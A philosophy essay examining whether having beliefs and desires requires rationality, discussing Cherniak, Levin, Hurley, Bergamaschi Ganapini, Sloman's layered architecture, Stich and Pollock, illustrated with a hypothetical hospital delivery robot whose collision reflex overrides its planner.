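Cherniak imagines someone who believes that it is raining, and that if it rains the dam will break. To see what the condition tolerates, we can give him a few more beliefs. Suppose he is camping below the dam, wants to survive, and believes that:

1. It has rained all night.
2. If it rains all night, the dam will break.
3. If the dam breaks, the campsite and the river road will flood.
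4. The only ways out are the river road and the hill path.

He also knows the volume of the reservoir and the shape of the valley. Which conclusions must he draw?

| Conclusion | To be ideally rational | To be pragmatically rational | To have these beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has rained all night and it has rained all night. | No | No | No |
| The water will reach the tent at 7.42. | Yes | No | No |
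| The hill path is the only safe way out. | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The dam will break. | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

The first conclusion is useless to him. The second would be useful, but he cannot do the calculation before the water arrives. Suppose he realises that the dam will break, packs his tent and drives off along the river road. He may die because he missed the third conclusion, but it would be absurd to infer that he never believed that the road would flood. He may even miss the fourth, perhaps because he learned about the dam years ago and has not connected it with the rain. He still evidently believes that it has rained, since he has put on a raincoat, moved his boots inside the tent and expects the ground to be muddy. Missing the fourth conclusion would be much stranger if he had both beliefs in mind, and Cherniak applies a stricter condition to beliefs that someone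 is currently considering.

These things could be missing as well. He might want dry boots but leave them outside, hang his washing on a line, and be astonished by the mud. He might do no better on another day, or if a friend told him to think about the rain. With enough of these failures, we would have no reason left to say that he believes it has rained, although no single failure would make the difference.

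By Cherniak's condition, his omissions are too many for him to have the four beliefs if crediting him with them and the desire to survive changes none of our expectations about anything he might do. Suppose instead that it raises the probability we give to his fleeing from 0.1 to 0.6. The attribution is then informative, even though we still give a 0.4 probability to his staying put.

Suppose the owner has told him that the campsite never floods, and he believes this too. His beliefs are now inconsistent, so we cannot be sure whether he will flee, but we can still predict the raincoat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection, which it traces to Dennett and Davidson, that someone with inconsistent beliefs has no view of the world, because no possible world is as he believes it to be. This objection seems hasty, since the camper has a clear view of the weather and the roads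 and is confused only about the campsite.

Finally, he could work everything out and conclude that he must leave at once by the hill path, but finish his breakfast before leaving. This would be strictly an irrational action. Like the phone call on the platform, it is compatible with the condition on action, provided that he acts on his beliefs often enough in other ways.

### Which inferences, and how many?

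The standard of "often enough" is open to objection. Dennett asked how we would choose a standard below perfection, and what could justify singling out one set of consequences as the one that earthlings, or ten-year-old girls, must believe. Anthony Appiah worried that the condition is too permissive to characterise agency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his worry with an agent that eliminates a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays. This agent satisfies the consistency condition but seems defective as a reasoner.

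Cherniak accepts that the condition is vague but denies that it is empty. Many different inferences count towards having a belief. Perhaps a few very obvious ones are indispensable, but someone can fail to make any one of the others and still have the belief. Someone who makes none of them does not have it. Vague concepts can also be useful. If a visitor is about to sit on an antique chair, it is enough to know that the chair is fragile, and there is no time to measure how much weight it can bear.

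He also thinks that psychology makes the condition less vague, because some inferences are much easier than others. Most people can see that if Bob waits whenever Ann is late, then Ann isn't late if Bob isn't waiting. It is harder to see that if there is someone whose lateness would make everyone wait, then everyone waits if everyone is late. Failing to make the easy inference is stronger evidence against having the belief than failing to make the harder one. Which inferences are easy depends on the creature, so expecting less of ten-year-olds than of adults is not arbitrary.

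This explains which inferences matter better than it explains how many a believer must make. A psychologist could rank every inference by difficulty without telling us what proportion of the easy ones a believer can miss. Cherniak can reply that there is no exact proportion, just as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. The reply seems right, but it means there is no definite answer to whether some very disordered agents have beliefs and desires.

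The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the further question of whether Alice must draw a conclusion that is obvious to her but not to a typical human. Cherniak ties the standard to the psychology of the particular subject, so he can judge Alice by her own abilities. But then we have to know how well she reasons before we can decide what she believes, and much of our evidence of how well she reasons comes from what she does with her beliefs.

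A realist may object here too that the hopeless camper could believe that it has rained, even if nobody could detect the belief. Cherniak has some sympathy with realism, since he objects to the ideal standard partly because it turns human beliefs into useful myths. He says that it isn't useful to regard the minimal conditions as definitions, but that they are too central to any workable theory of belief for a few apparent counterexamples to overturn them. That is a good reason to keep the conditions in a theory, but a weaker reason to think that undetectable beliefs are impossible.

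### Regular mistakes and islands of reason

Levin (1988), in *Must Reasons be Rational?*, denies that the principles connecting beliefs and desires with behaviour must be those of logic and decision theory, or even principles that generally get things right. She also denies that they must resemble our own, so a creature's reasons could make sense of its behaviour even if it reasoned badly in ways that no human does. She proposes considerably weaker conditions and argues that ascriptions of belief and desire that meet them can still describe and explain what a creature does.

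Her denials challenge Cherniak's argument, because prediction seems to require regularity more than soundness. A creature might, for example, always infer "*p*" from "*q*" and "if *p* then *q*". If it believed that dogs bark when burglars come, it would conclude from any barking that there was a burglar. Once we knew its habit, we could predict its behaviour very well. Cherniak could answer that if the creature *never* reasoned soundly from the belief, we would have no grounds for saying that it believed "if *p* then *q*" instead of "if *q* then *p*". That reply makes it plausible that some sound inferences are necessary, but not that they must outnumber the unsound ones.

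An agent may also reason soundly only about certain subjects or in certain situations. Hurley argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons that they cannot carry over to other contexts. She requires that the animal be able to pursue the same goal by different means as its perceptions change, and that it be able to make mistakes, but not that it be able to use information wherever it is relevant. A monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, might work out that A dominates C and use this in pursuing various goals, yet be unable to work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third.

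Laboratory rats show a division of this kind. Hurley cites Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, who argue that rats press levers intentionally, because they press less when pressing no longer produces food. Yet rats keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even when approaching makes the experimenter withhold it. The pattern reverses when experimenters pair sugar with nausea. The rats immediately approach less, but they keep pressing the lever until they have encountered the sugar again.

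The psychologist Sarah Boysen let a chimpanzee called Sheba point to one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the other dish to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount, and so kept getting the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began pointing to the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

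Sheba may have had a reason to point to the smaller amount only when she was dealing with symbols, or she may have had the reason all along and been unable to resist reaching for the larger pile. In a later experiment with five chimpanzees, three did as well with a numeral in one dish and sweets in the other as with two numerals. Hurley thinks this favours the first explanation, since sweets should be harder to resist beside a numeral than beside more sweets. But she uses the case only to show what context-bound reasons could look like. On the second explanation, Sheba's pointing to the larger pile goes against her desires, and is either an irrational action or something closer to a reflex.

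Hurley's islands suggest a reply to the example of the Tuesday reasoner. A creature that is rational only about rank, or only about numerals, does seem to have some beliefs about those things. If the Tuesday reasoner seems less likely to have beliefs, that may be because the day of the week has nothing to do with what its beliefs would be about, whereas monkeys could easily have evolved a special ability to reason about rank.

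### Reacting to one's own incoherence

Cherniak's condition applies to an agent's beliefs as a set. Bergamaschi Ganapini, in *Belief's Minimal Rationality*, looks instead for what makes a single attitude a belief. If beliefs had to be mostly rational, she argues, many attitudes that we happily call beliefs would not qualify. But if sincere assertion were enough, as some philosophers hold, we could not distinguish beliefs from other attitudes, because people sometimes sincerely assert things they only think they believe. She proposes that an attitude is a belief only if detecting an incoherence involving it prompts a push to restore coherence. The detection need not be conscious, and the response can be automatic. If the response clearly fails, the person feels distress.

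Lewis said he once believed that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could hold all three beliefs because he never considered them together. Bergamaschi Ganapini thinks it would be very surprising if he noticed the conflict and did nothing. Her condition for belief is that someone who notices such a conflict feels pressure to resolve it. Andrew Huddleston describes a man with a superstition that people who clink glasses without making eye contact will have seven years of bad sex. The man knows that this is false and is untroubled by the conflict, so by her condition he does not believe it. Imagination does not create this pressure either, since a person can imagine being an elephant today and a mouse tomorrow without feeling that anything has gone wrong.

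Restoring coherence does not necessarily make a person more rational overall. Bergamaschi Ganapini cites an experiment in which children thought less of a toy after being told they could not play with it. If the woman on the platform watches her train leave and decides she never much wanted to catch it, she removes a conflict by misrepresenting what she wanted. On this account, her excuse is evidence that she had the belief and desire that her action conflicted with.

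The condition may be too strong for people who are at ease with their failings. Fred left his umbrella at home, though he knew he had judged it better to take it. If he made no excuses and felt no discomfort, Bergamaschi Ganapini seems committed to denying that he believed he ought to take it. She could say that his discomfort was too slight to notice, but then it would be hard to show that anyone lacked it.

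A creature that never detects its own incoherence could also satisfy the condition while ignoring everything it supposedly believed and wanted, because the condition applies only after detection. To rule this out, one would need to add something like Cherniak's requirement that the creature act on some of its beliefs.

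## The case that architecture, not rational behaviour, makes a mental state

Cherniak and Bergamaschi Ganapini require less of a believer than Dennett and Davidson do, but all four look at how well the believer's attitudes and actions fit together. Sloman looks instead at the believer's internal organisation. Sloman and Logan (1998), in *Cognition and Affect*, propose that words such as "believes", "desires" and "intends" rest on assumptions about information-processing architectures, not merely on the intentional stance. If they are right, an agent has beliefs and desires when its parts perform the right functions, and how rationally it behaves is a separate question.

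### Concepts that presuppose an architecture

Sloman (1996), in *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, uses "architecture" for the large-scale division of a system into parts with different functions. A description of a company's architecture, in this sense, lists its departments and how they deal with one another, but not its building or staff.

Some questions about a system make sense only if it has a certain architecture. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, gives examples from computing. If a computer has no file manager, one cannot ask how efficiently it defragments its files. If an operating system always runs each program to the end before starting another, one cannot ask how many levels of priority its interrupts have. Sloman thinks many mental concepts also require a certain architecture. A newborn baby, for instance, probably lacks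 the mechanisms needed to feel humiliated or to have a strong ambition to be president.

An architectural account of beliefs and desires is compatible with the fact that people talked about them long before anyone had heard of information processing. People also talked about iron and carbon long before they knew about atoms. Atomic theory explained what these substances were and allowed chemists to distinguish isotopes, which nobody had thought of before. Sloman expects a theory of the mind's architecture to refine our concept of belief in a similar way without abolishing it. But he notes that all matter has the same underlying architecture, whereas minds may have many, so a concept that fits adult humans may not fit a bat.

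The parts of a mind need not be physically separate. A chess program has one component that generates moves and another that evaluates them, but someone who opened the computer would not find two corresponding pieces of hardware. These components belong to a virtual machine, which exists in software and could run on quite different hardware. Events in the virtual machine still have effects, since a decision to castle changes what appears on the screen. But much of what happens inside it never shows in its behaviour, and Sloman concludes from this that mental states cannot be analysed purely in terms of inputs and outputs.

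Sloman therefore has to disagree with Dennett about Ruth and Sally, the two robots that behave exactly like Mary. If Sally looked up each movement in a table covering every situation Mary could ever meet, she would be as predictable from the intentional stance as Ruth, but she would have no component that stores information, compares plans or generates motives. On Sloman's view, she would presumably have none of Mary's beliefs.

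### The layers and the mechanisms that connect them

Sloman's architecture has three layers, which he thinks evolved at different times. In the reactive layer, which is the oldest, signals from the senses pass through dedicated circuits to the muscles or motors. Each response happens as soon as its triggering conditions hold, unless another reactive mechanism inhibits it. Many responses can run at once because each has its own circuit. A purely reactive agent cannot represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting. Sloman suggests that insects may be purely reactive, and that their inflexibility does not matter as long as their responses suit the environment they live in.

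An agent needs a deliberative layer when it meets situations it has no ready response to. This layer assembles new sequences of actions and evaluates them before the agent acts. If an agent has to make *K* choices, each from *N* kinds of action, there are about *N*<sup>*K*</sup> possible sequences, so ten kinds of action and six choices give a million. Trying them all would take far too long, and some would probably be fatal. The agent therefore needs a temporary memory in which it can build several plans, compare them and discard most of them. Unlike the circuits of the reactive layer, this workspace has to serve many different tasks, so it can easily become overloaded.

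Practice can relieve the overload. Sloman suggests that an agent can transfer a worked-out plan to the reactive layer, which then carries it out while the agent deliberates about something else. He thinks this happens when people learn to drive or to sight-read music.

Meta-management, the third layer, monitors and evaluates deliberation. It might detect that the agent has spent all morning on an insoluble problem, or that pursuing one goal keeps spoiling another. It can also monitor itself, so Sloman sees no need for a fourth layer. But it cannot observe everything, and the information it gets about the lower layers may be simplified and misleading. Sloman compares it to the senior management of a large organisation.

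An alarm mechanism extends the reactive layer. It receives signals from all the main parts of the agent and can interrupt or redirect any of them. It has to act before a danger arrives or an opportunity passes, so it responds to patterns rather than making elaborate inferences. Sloman calls such alarms "fast but stupid" and expects them to make mistakes, though training may improve them.

The agent also has mechanisms that can generate new motives while it is still deliberating. Sloman and Poli, who designed a software toolkit for experimenting with agents of this kind, want an agent to have several independent sources of motivation and to be able to reflect on which motives to adopt. If every new motive could interrupt, the agent would never finish a plan. An attention filter therefore blocks motives below a threshold, which varies with the urgency and importance of what the agent is doing.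 The ringing phone gives the woman on the platform a motive to answer it, and a stricter filter might have kept that motive from interrupting her dash for the train.

Finally, a long-term memory stores what the agent has learnt. Deliberation draws on this memory and on current sensory input. Unlike the temporary workspace, the memory has to preserve information through long periods when the agent does not use it.

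All these parts work at the same time and can interfere with one another, and the higher layers do not always override the lower ones. Sloman uses this to distinguish three classes of emotion. Many kinds of fear need only a reactive layer, perhaps with an alarm. Apprehension and relief also need a deliberative layer, because they depend on thoughts about what may happen or might have happened. Grief, infatuation and humiliation need a third layer, meta-management, because they involve a partial loss of control over one's own attention, and an animal without that layer has no such control.

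This last class suggests that at least some mental states consist partly in a failure of control. Someone who cannot stop thinking about a dead friend during an important meeting is not directing her thoughts as she would like, and we would be less inclined to call her state grief if she could. A defender of the rationality requirement can answer that the requirement concerns beliefs and desires, and that grief presupposes many of those, such as the belief that the friend is dead. So the example does not refute the requirement, but it shows that we can explain what a mental state is by describing a mechanism and how it gets disrupted.

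Sloman describes the architecture as speculation, and according to the University of Birmingham's documentation for the toolkit, researchers had implemented only fragments of the version meant to resemble a human mind. His claim that mental concepts presuppose some architecture does not depend on the details of this one, though his explanations of particular mental states do.

### Belief-like and desire-like states

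A thermostat is a simple system with two states that play different roles. A metal strip bends as the room warms or cools, and someone sets a dial to the temperature they want. If the strip's bend indicates that the room is colder than the dial setting, the thermostat turns on the heating. The room's temperature changes the strip but not the dial, and the dial affects the room through the heating. The strip is therefore belief-like and the dial desire-like, although few people would say that a thermostat believes the room is cold.

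Sloman similarly distinguishes three kinds of information that an organism uses. One is about what is the case, and another is about what to do or avoid. The third simply produces behaviour, such as a blink, when activated.

In a more complex agent, a belief-like state does more than the strip can. The senses and the agent's inferences update it, memory stores it, and deliberation can use it in pursuing any goal to which it is relevant. A desire-like state persists while the world fails to match it, competes with other motives, and prompts the agent to look for plans that would make the world match it. A state can have one of these functions and sometimes fail to perform it, just as a heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood.

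### A delivery robot

A hospital robot that delivers medicine can illustrate the difference between the functions of these states and the behaviour they produce. It travels at one metre per second and has five relevant components.

| Component | What it does | Place in the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Map store | Records the length of every corridor and whether it is open. A camera updates the record as the robot passes. | Long-term memory |
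| Goal list | Holds the deliveries to be made, each with a deadline and an importance from 0 to 10. | Store of motives |
| Planner | Takes the most important delivery, works out the possible routes from the map, chooses the quickest and sends instructions to the wheels. | Deliberative layer |
| Collision reflex | Brakes and turns away when anything comes within 50 centimetres, without consulting the map or the goals. | Reactive layer, acting as an alarm |
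| Attention filter | Lets a new request interrupt the planner only if its urgency, from 0 to 10, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 3 when the robot is idle and 7 during a delivery. | Attention filter |

Suppose the robot is at the pharmacy and has to take insulin to Ward 4, a delivery of importance 9. Its map shows two open routes, the east corridor at 60 metres and the west corridor at 100 metres. The planner compares travel times of 60 and 100 seconds and chooses the east corridor. On the way, the robot receives a request to collect laundry, with an urgency of 5. This is below the threshold of 7, so the filter holds the request until the robot has delivered the insulin and the threshold has dropped to 3.

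If the map had shown the east corridor as closed, the robot would have gone west. If its goal had been to fetch sheets from a cupboard in the east corridor, the same map entry would have guided it to the cupboard. If someone had deleted the delivery from the goal list, the map would have stayed the same, but the robot would have had no reason to leave the pharmacy. So the map entry meets the definition of a belief used so far, and the goal meets that of a desire.

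It has no meta-management. It could not notice, for example, that its planner takes so long to compare routes that deliveries keep arriving late.

The reflex could make the robot veer away from a drifting balloon, a fault could alter an entry in its map, or a trivial request with an inflated urgency could get past the filter and make the robot abandon the insulin. None of these faults need affect the rest of the map or the goal list. An engineer who inspected the robot after it veered away would still find "insulin to Ward 4" at the top of the list and a planner computing a route there.

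### Why an agent may depart from rationality

In his 1994 paper, Sloman objects that Dennett's intentional stance and Newell's knowledge level both assume that the agent is rational. He lists several things that can make an agent depart from rationality:

- Its design may serve other goals than its own.
- Its design may be imperfect.
- It may not have finished developing.
- Some part of it may malfunction.
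- Its software may do surprising things.

Dennett treats such departures as breakdowns, but Sloman's list gives reason to expect them in any complex agent, even one in which nothing has broken.

An agent's design can serve goals other than the agent's own, because evolution favours whatever helps genes spread. Sloman remarks that agents may sometimes have to behave in a way that is not rational "from the agent's viewpoint" for their genes to be perpetuated. If a bird flies at a hawk to drive it away from her chicks, and she wants to protect them more than she wants to survive, her attack may be rational. But if she wants above all to survive, and the sight of a hawk near the nest triggers an attack that overrides this desire, she acts against what she most wants, even though the mechanism is working as it evolved to. Evolution can produce the same behaviour by giving an animal a suitable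 desire or a response that bypasses its desires, and only the second is an example of irrational action.

Imperfect design is unavoidable, because every complex design involves trade-offs. A mechanism useful for one purpose can have harmful side-effects, and Sloman adds that some mechanisms may come from random mutations and contribute nothing to fitness. He doubts that AI researchers can build agents with all of our strengths and none of our limitations, because the mechanisms that give us those strengths may inevitably cause some of the limitations. For example, a faster reflex leaves less time to find out whether the object ahead is a child or a balloon, and a filter strict enough to block every trivial request will eventually block an important one.

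Agents that develop by interacting with a complicated world can also acquire false generalisations, harmful tastes and poor plans. Sloman cites addiction as evidence. But the causes he describes explain other defects as well as irrational action. A false generalisation may lead to an action that is rational given what the agent believes, and an addict may want the drug more than anything else. An addict acts irrationally in the strict sense only if she takes the drug against the balance of her own desires. Similarly, a bug can change what an agent believes or wants without making it act against its beliefs and desires, or make it act against them without changing them.

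John Pollock also explains irrationality by architecture, but traces it to a single source. In *Irrationality and cognition*, he argues that people act and believe irrationally because they have difficulty overriding built-in "shortcut modules", which make thinking more efficient. This fits someone who grabs the ringing phone out of habit better than it fits a software bug, which may save no time, so Sloman's longer list seems better suited to agents in general. Pollock also holds that a theory of rationality describes contingent features of a cognitive architecture. If so, anyone who uses the norms of rationality to decide what every possible believer must be like first has to explain why every believer must share those features.

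Sloman concluded in 1994 that we should look for rationality in an agent's design, not its behaviour. By 2002 he had put the point more strongly, writing that "there is no requirement of rationality". He added that most reactive mechanisms are neither rational nor irrational, since they simply react. This is true, but it doesn't follow that the whole agent is neither. The robot's collision reflex is neither rational nor irrational, but if it makes the robot abandon the insulin, we can still ask whether that was irrational of the robot.

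### The argument in premises

One can put the argument of Sloman and Logan together as follows:

1. To have beliefs and desires is to have an architecture in which some states have the job of recording how things are, others have the job of setting how things are to be, and further components use them together to produce action.
2. Whether an agent has such an architecture depends on what its components are and how they interact.
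3. An architecture of this kind can produce actions that go against the agent's own beliefs and desires.
4. Producing such an action need not remove any of the components or change their jobs.
5. So an agent can act irrationally and still have beliefs and desires.

Premise 3 is hard to deny given the list of causes, and premise 4 is plausible for any single action. But the conclusion refutes only version 1 of the requirement, that every action of an agent with beliefs and desires is rational. Sloman's opponents Davidson and Cherniak also accept that believers sometimes act irrationally, so the conclusion does not yet distinguish his view from theirs.

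To refute version 2, which requires most of an agent's actions to be rational, Sloman needs a stronger form of premise 4, that an agent could keep its architecture even if it nearly always acted irrationally. Suppose someone sets the robot's collision reflex to respond at five metres instead of 50 centimetres. In a busy hospital, the robot would now spend all day braking and turning and hardly ever deliver anything, though its planner would still work out sensible routes. When an engineer corrected the distance, the robot would set off for Ward 4 at once, without having to learn the map or acquire the goal again, presumably because it had them all along.

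Cherniak could also accept this, because his conditions concern what an agent would do in other circumstances, and the robot would act sensibly if the corridor were empty. But he and Sloman would explain the case differently. For Sloman, the map and the goal list explain why the robot would act sensibly if nothing interfered, so its sensible behaviour is a result of its beliefs and desires and good evidence of them. On a view that identifies having beliefs with being disposed to act sensibly, there is nothing further to explain. Sloman's account seems preferable here, because the engineer can read the map while the reflex is still set at five metres and correctly predict what the robot will do once she has changed the reflex.

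Premise 1 is the most controversial. In a doctoral thesis, Aguilera objects that some computational criteria for having a mind also fit artefacts that have none, and argues that norms of rationality constrain psychological description. This objection will appeal to anyone who finds it absurd that a medicine trolley has beliefs. But an architectural criterion can also be strict. Dennett's intentional systems include chess computers, but Sloman denied that the chess programs and theorem provers of his day cared about succeeding. However much they might appear to want something, he argued, they lacked the architecture for human-like wanting and caring. But Sloman does not say exactly which components are enough for belief, partly because he thinks our mental concepts have no precise boundaries.

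Premise 1 also implies that people have no beliefs if their brains contain nothing like the required architecture, which is the kind of scientific discovery that worried Dennett. Sloman can reply that we would revise our account of the architecture before giving up beliefs, as chemists revised their account of water without concluding that there was none. But this reply works only if premise 1 requires very little, because a version that lists particular layers and stores could turn out to be false of people. A weaker version may amount to little more than the claim that something inside people plays the role of beliefs and desires.

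### Stich's intentional systems without rationality

Stich proposes a smaller change to Dennett's theory. He would remove two features from the idea of an intentional system: its instrumentalism, which treats beliefs as useful devices for prediction and not as real states, and its reliance on ideal rationality. He thinks this "derationalized" version would give a better account of both commonsense notions such as belief and how cognitive science works.

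An observer who does not assume ideal rationality can predict an agent's behaviour from whatever regularities the agent actually follows. For example, the observer can use the gambler's fallacy to predict a bet on heads after a run of tails, and need not treat the bet as a breakdown.

Sloman and Stich agree that a person's beliefs are real and need not form an ideally rational whole. Stich wants to improve an account of commonsense notions, which people developed largely to deal with one another, whereas Sloman starts with the space of possible designs, in which human minds occupy a small region. The delivery robot makes mistakes that no human would make, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing about its reflex and its filter, and knowing how people usually err helps little.

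Stich's approach has an advantage when applied to people, however, because we know a good deal about how they err but don't know their full architecture. Sloman admits that no test, including examining behaviour or brain anatomy, is guaranteed to reveal an agent's virtual machine. Even if architecture made belief attributions true, we would have to attribute beliefs to other people on other grounds.

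### Designed to be rational

One could object that Sloman's advice to look for rationality in the design brings the requirement back. If only an agent with a rational design can have beliefs and desires, then version 4 of the requirement is true, and Sloman has only moved the requirement from the agent's behaviour to its design.

The answer depends on what makes a design rational. A design might be rational if the agent would always act rationally when nothing malfunctioned. Sloman cannot require this, since the bird's attack on the hawk is not a malfunction and his other examples include harmful side-effects of normal mechanisms. Or a design might be rational if it meets some set of demands well. But the demands may be those of spreading genes, and a design that meets them well may make the agent act against its own desires, and so irrationally by its own standards.

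Part of the requirement still seems to hold. If the robot had a map store and a goal list but no planner or other component that ever used either of them to choose an action, they would not be beliefs and desires. So an agent with beliefs and desires needs at least one component whose job is to choose actions based on both. This is a weak version of the design claim. An agent can satisfy it even if other components nearly always prevent it from doing what that component selects, as the robot with the oversensitive reflex shows.

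We still need to explain what gives a component its job. An engineer designed the robot's planner to find quick routes, but nobody designed the bird, and Sloman denies that every mental mechanism exists because it was beneficial. He therefore needs to explain a component's job at least partly by what it does in the system now. Suppose a bug reverses the planner's comparison, so that it always chooses the slowest route. We would say that the robot still wants to be quick and that its planner is faulty. But if a component's job is what it does now, why not say instead that the planner works perfectly and the robot wants to be slow?

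The robot's other components suggest that it doesn't want to be late, because otherwise there would be no point in its goal list containing deadlines or its filter protecting deliveries from interruption. This evidence comes from inside the machine, so it is available even when behaviour doesn't settle the question. But the argument relies on one description making better sense of the components as a whole, and Davidson would recognise this as a version of his own argument. Still, requiring an agent's components to largely fit together is different from requiring its actions to be largely rational.

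### What fixes the content

An agent's architecture also does not seem to determine what its beliefs are about. A second robot could have exactly the same components and records but work in another hospital with the same floor plan. Its entry for the east corridor would match the first robot's in every internal detail but concern a different corridor. If someone blocked the corridor in the first hospital, the first robot's entry would become false and the second robot's would remain true.

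Sloman accepts this. He says a thought about the Eiffel Tower gets its content partly from internal mechanisms and partly from the thinker's spatial and causal relations to the tower, a point he credits to the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Premise 2 therefore needs to be amended to say that an agent's beliefs depend on its surroundings as well as its components. The amendment does not make rational behaviour a condition, because being in a certain hospital is not a form of rational behaviour.

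But causal relations may not be enough. Suppose the map store marks an open corridor with a 1 and a closed one with a 0. What makes the 1 mean "open"? Two connections support this reading:

- On the way in, the camera writes a 1 when it sees that a corridor is open.
- On the way out, the planner sends the robot only down corridors marked 1.

In a robot that works properly, the camera and the planner support the same reading of the map's digits. If a bug made the planner choose only corridors marked 0, the robot would keep running into closed doors, but the way the camera writes the digits would still be a reason to read 1 as "open", so we could say that the robot acts against its own map. If the camera also wrote its digits at random, we would have no reason to prefer either reading, and it would be hard to argue that the map represented anything.

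A belief-like state needs some reliable connection to what it represents, but that connection does not have to depend on rational action. A thermometer reading means that it is 20 degrees because the mercury reliably follows the temperature, even though the thermometer is not rational. People reach most beliefs about remote or abstract matters by inference, however, so a defender of the rationality requirement can argue that this inference must be at least partly sound for the beliefs to keep their content.

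Desires pose a harder problem for Sloman. No camera connects the entry "insulin to Ward 4" to what it represents, because the insulin is not there yet. We can appeal to what the pharmacist meant when she typed the entry, but nobody typed in the bird's desires. The bird's state seems to be a desire for food rather than water mainly because it tends to make her look for food until she has eaten. If so, an architecture cannot give the bird that desire without also giving her some tendency to act suitably on it, at least when no other component interferes.

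## Impulses from reactive subsystems

The hospital robot's collision reflex can interfere in this way. Suppose the robot is carrying the insulin down the east corridor to Ward 4 when a balloon drifts out of a doorway half a metre ahead. The robot's memory contains an entry that balloons are harmless and that it can push through them. The camera detects a balloon, and the planner starts to compare two options. Carrying on would get the robot to the ward in 30 seconds, while braking and turning away would take 45. The planner needs two seconds for this comparison, but the reflex responds to anything within half a metre in a twentieth of a second. The robot therefore brakes and swerves towards the wall before the planner ranks carrying on first.

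The swerve goes against what the robot's own beliefs and desires favour, even if the robot had not yet ranked its options when it swerved, because its entries about the balloon, the route and the insulin together already favoured carrying on. If the balloon is visible from ten metres away, the planner has plenty of time to finish its ranking, and the robot still swerves at 50 centimetres because the reflex does not use the ranking.

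The reflex may even select between options, for instance by turning left when the signal from the right-hand sensor is stronger. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) notes that some researchers would apply the term "deliberative" to any component that evaluates two possibilities and picks one. Sloman calls a simple competition between signals only "proto-deliberative". The reflex can pick left over right without representing where either turn would take the robot, so it is not a second planner with its own beliefs and desires.

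### What the robot does next

Someone who sees only the swerve might think, for example, that the robot no longer wants to deliver the insulin, or that it now believes the corridor is blocked. These explanations lead to different predictions about what the robot will do in the next few minutes.

| Explanation of the swerve | What the robot would do next |
|---|---|
| It has lost the goal of delivering the insulin. | Collect the laundry, because its attention filter drops to the idle threshold of 3 and the laundry request has an urgency of 5. |
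| It believes the east corridor is blocked. | Turn back and take the west corridor. |
| It believes balloons are dangerous. | Plan a route round the next balloon as soon as the camera detects one. |
| Only the reflex was responsible. | Carry on down the east corridor, head straight for the next balloon, and swerve again at 50 centimetres. |

If the robot behaves as in the last row, we have good evidence that it kept the relevant beliefs and desires throughout. We can often apply the same test to people. Someone who leaps back from a grass snake, laughs, and steps over it probably believed all along that grass snakes are harmless, or at least could draw on that belief within a second of leaping.

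We cannot fully determine from behaviour alone which explanation is right. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) points out that a genetically determined escape reaction can look exactly like the flight of an animal that understands a threat and decides to flee. He argues that infinitely many architectures could, in principle, produce the same lifetime of behaviour. The table is useful because we know roughly how the robot works and are choosing among four explanations that fit its design. For a bird, we would first have to guess at the design.

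### Why a fast mechanism misfires

If the engineer made the reflex identify an object before responding, the robot could stop too late. Suppose the robot needs 30 centimetres to stop, and a child steps out of the doorway 50 centimetres ahead. The present reflex uses 5 centimetres, which leaves 45. A check that took a further 0.3 seconds would use another 30 and leave 15, so the robot would hit the child. Starting the check at 80 centimetres would help only with objects that the robot meets at that distance, and the child appears at 50. Halving the robot's speed would help with the child, but would double the time of every delivery.

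A designer who cannot have a reflex that is both fast and discriminating may still want a fast but crude one. Suppose 1,000 things come within half a metre of the robot each year, of which 995 are harmless and 5 are people it would injure without the reflex. At 15 seconds each, the needless swerves take about four hours a year. Unless many of those seconds matter as much as an injury, the designer should keep the reflex. She can foresee that it will make the robot act against its own ranking 995 times a year, but it is still rational for her to install it.

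Sloman reports a similar argument that he and Monica Croucher made in 1981. They held that any robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs mechanisms that can interrupt its other processes, and that such mechanisms inevitably make emotional states possible. Some readers thought they were claiming that intelligence requires emotions. Sloman calls this a misreading, because a side-effect of a necessary mechanism need not itself be necessary. For example, a robot that never met a balloon would still need the reflex but would never swerve at a balloon. The argument therefore supports the claim that a well-designed agent can act irrationally, but not that it must.

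Human perception relies on crude rules too. Borg (2022), in *In Defence of Individual Rationality*, gives an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people judge how far away something is by how blurred it looks. The rule works fairly well in clear weather, but in rain it makes objects seem further away than they are. A driver who brakes late for this reason is in error about the distance, but she acts sensibly given what she believes. The robot's reflex, by contrast, bypasses its beliefs, which remain true.

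### Modules that reasoning can override

Pollock also divides cognition into fast and slow parts. His lecture slides *Rational Agents* describe "quick and inflexible" (Q&I) modules, such as the one that lets a fielder catch a baseball without calculating its path. Explicit reasoning is slower but far more flexible. It deals with cases that no module covers, and it monitors the modules and overrides them where necessary. On this picture, a rational agent is a bundle of Q&I modules with explicit reasoning on top. People normally go along with a module unless they have a reason not to. *Irrationality and cognition* attributes irrationality to the difficulty of overriding a module when they do have such a reason.

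This account fits people better than it fits the robot, whose planner has no connection to the reflex and so cannot override it. Pollock says in *Rational Cognition* that a norm that an agent could never comply with is not one of the norms that make up its rationality. He also excludes from rationality processes that the agent cannot monitor, such as the early stages of vision. A person who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk but is not irrational for seeing them. Pollock would presumably say that the robot's swerve is neither rational nor irrational, even though it conflicts with the robot's goals.

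Suppose the engineer now adds a connection that lets the planner suppress the reflex for a particular object. Suppression usually works, but a large enough object sets off the reflex anyway. The robot identifies a huge balloon ten metres away, tries to suppress the reflex, and swerves anyway. This time the robot has failed at something it can usually do, so its case is much closer to that of a person who tells herself not to flinch on a fairground ride and flinches. It is still unclear whether the robot has acted irrationally or merely failed to prevent a reflex. It would be a clearer case of irrationality if the robot could have tried harder.

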